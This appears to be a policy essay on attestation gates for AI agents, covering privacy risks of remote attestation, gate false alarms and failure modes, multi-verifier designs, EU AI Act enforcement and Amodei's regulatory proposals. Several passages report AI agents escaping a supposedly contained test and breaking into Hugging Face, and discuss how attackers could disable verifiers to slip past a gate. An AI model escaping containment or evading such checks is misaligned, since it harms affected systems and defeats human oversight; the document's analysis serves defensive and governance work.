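Suppose a volunteer changes one line of an open-source agent so that it works with a screen reader for blind users. The change gives the agent a new hash, so a gate that accepts only approved hashes refuses it. A large company can pay for another approval, but the volunteer probably can't. In 2023 the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term technical design, warned that services could use attestation to shut out visitors because of their software or hardware.

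In *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, an Internet-Draft due to expire on 23 November, Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) examine what happens when the party demanding the report is malicious. They argue that the RATS architecture covers this only in passing, because it assumes that a machine reports on itself to earn trust. Their term "coercive uses" refers to cases where a verifier or relying party exploits the check to extract information that the machine would otherwise keep private. For instance, a website might demand a full software list before it admits an agent, then sell the list or use it to plan an attack.

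The draft sorts sensitive information into four kinds:

| Kind | Examples | How somebody could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-related information | A name or other details that identify a person | Finding out who is behind a machine |
| Identifiers | Serial numbers, public keys | Following one machine from service to service |
| Fingerprints | Lists of installed software or attached devices | The same, even if no single item is unique |
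| Vendor information | Manufacturer, model, firmware version | Excluding rival products or forcing owners to replace old ones |

It is easy to overlook that a report can identify the machine that sends it. Suppose a report lists the versions of six components, and one machine in ten shares each version, independently of the others. Then only one machine in a million matches on all six. AI agents may be even easier to recognise. If a company writes its own system prompt, the prompt's hash is probably unique to that company's agents, and Agent Trust Infrastructure calls for that hash.

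Ounsworth and Tschofenig propose that, before sending a report, the machine check a list of verifiers it trusts and the kinds of information each may request. They also propose that it encrypt the sensitive parts so that only the verifier can read them. Encryption matters most in a background check, where the relying party handles the report on its way to the verifier.

The verifier then sends the relying party as little information as possible, perhaps only "baseline satisfied". If the result contains several facts, selective disclosure lets the machine reveal only some of them. A zero-knowledge proof goes further and reveals only that a statement is true. For example, a machine could prove that its firmware is version 4.2 or later without revealing the exact version.

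With these methods the verifier still learns a great deal, and encryption can't stop it from keeping what it has read. The methods also conflict with a defence described earlier, in which a verifier accepts only named processors so that a key stolen from any other processor is useless, because that defence needs a permanent identifier. The best compromise is for the verifier to check the identifier but not share it with the relying party.

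A machine's main protection is its ability to refuse to answer, but if the gate is compulsory, an owner who refuses loses the connection. The draft says that offices and data centres may need to know a machine's vendor, but that a device on the open internet should not reveal it without its owner's explicit consent. Consent means little if the alternative is having no internet access, so a compulsory gate would need legal limits on what its operator may ask.

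### When the gate refuses the wrong system

Suppose a gate checks 100,000 agents a day and ten of them are unsafe. If it catches all ten and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the others, it turns away about 100 safe agents, and only one refusal in eleven is correct. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to approve exceptions without reviewing them.

The gate can also break down. If it fails closed, it blocks every connection it can't check, which could cut off an agent that orders blood for a hospital or helps run a power grid. Failing open avoids this by admitting everything during a fault, but it also lets in an attacker who can disable the verifier.

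The two faults that a gate's operators should fear most are an expired certificate and a faulty update, and ordinary networks have already had both. In December 2018 a certificate expired in Ericsson's software for mobile networks. Up to 32 million people in the UK who relied on O2's network lost mobile data for most of a day, although nothing was wrong with their phones. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

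Using several verifiers reduces the danger from a single fault. The table assumes that each verifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, that they fail independently, and that the gate fails closed.

| Approval required from | Time without approvals, per year | Verifiers an attacker must control to admit an unsafe system | Verifiers an attacker must disable to block a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 8.8 hours | 1 | 1 |
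| Either of two | 32 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 17.5 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 95 seconds | 2 | 2 |

Two out of three is the best of these rules, and Guillotine's administrators vote on a similar principle. But if all three verifiers run the same software, one faulty update can stop them all at once, as a CrowdStrike update did to computers at unrelated companies. The verifiers should run different software, install updates on different days, and have certificates that expire on different dates.

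A gate could also let admitted agents keep working for a grace period after it loses contact with the verifier. Four hours would cover most short faults, though not one like O2's. It would also give four hours of access to an attacker who altered an agent and then disabled the verifier. A hospital could reduce that risk by keeping only a few essential destinations open during a fault and blocking new agents. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, the gate should fail closed at once, and nobody should build an essential service on such a model.

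Legal checks can fail open too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would therefore let models through unexamined. Without the deadline, however, a slow evaluator could hold up a safe model indefinitely.

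### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control.

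The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives examiners unusually deep access. The Commission can demand a model's parameters, the machines that run it and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the examiners did. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

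*Article 93* also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but the company first gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

The summer's break-ins are the first serious test of these powers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In its first requests to developers, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

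It isn't clear that the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports uncertainty about how these rules apply to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly because the testers intended the model to stay inside the test environment.

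The Commission may have a better argument. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that developers of models covered by the Act must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. On that reading, a careless test could break the rules for a model the developer later sells. The argument is weaker against OpenAI, since most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model the company never meant to release.

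Although the Act doesn't say so explicitly, Pistillo also argues that it probably covers models a developer uses only inside the company, unless the developer built and uses them solely for scientific research. California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of advanced models.

### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

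Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for stronger rules. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and outlined a law with five elements:

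- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- control of the overall pace of the most advanced development

The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

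David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which usually means a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised the opposite objection to Amodei's earlier essay, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

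Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't show that the proposals are bad, and a government able to stop Anthropic's own training would hardly be under its control. But a rich company can survive audits and delays that might ruin a smaller one. A network gate would add to that advantage, because a specification modelled on the leading company's product could keep its rivals off the network entirely.

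### Permission to release and permission to connect

These laws and proposals regulate how developers train, use or sell models. None of them requires an AI system to pass a safety check before it connects to a network, and no well-known law elsewhere does. China's 2023 rules on generative AI make some providers carry out a security assessment for services they offer to the public, but a company can use a model internally without one.

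The difference matters because an unreleased model can still be online. An order keeping OpenAI's research model off the market would not have protected Hugging Face. The Commission can request safety measures, and could perhaps use that power to have a model isolated from the internet, but only after an evaluation had raised serious concern about large-scale harm.

The CircleID article comes closer to a rule about connection. It proposes that governments buy AI services only from providers whose answers pass through a standard checking protocol, and that services open to children meet the same condition. Its precedent is email, where a few large mail companies required senders to adopt certain protocols and the rest of the industry followed to keep access to those companies' users. The article's author wrote the proposed protocol and declares a direct interest in it. The check would apply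 to what a model tells its users, so it would do little to stop an agent from attacking other computers.

Governments have long set conditions on connecting other equipment. AT&T used to forbid its US telephone customers from attaching other companies' devices, arguing that they could damage the network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission struck down that ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to telephone lines. AT&T then required customers to connect such devices through protective equipment that it supplied. In the 1970s the commission replaced this requirement with public technical standards, and any device that met them could connect. The standards still protected the network, but AT&T no longer decided whose products were safe. Writing such a standard was much easier for telephones than it would be for AI, because engineers could measure the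 voltages that would damage a line.
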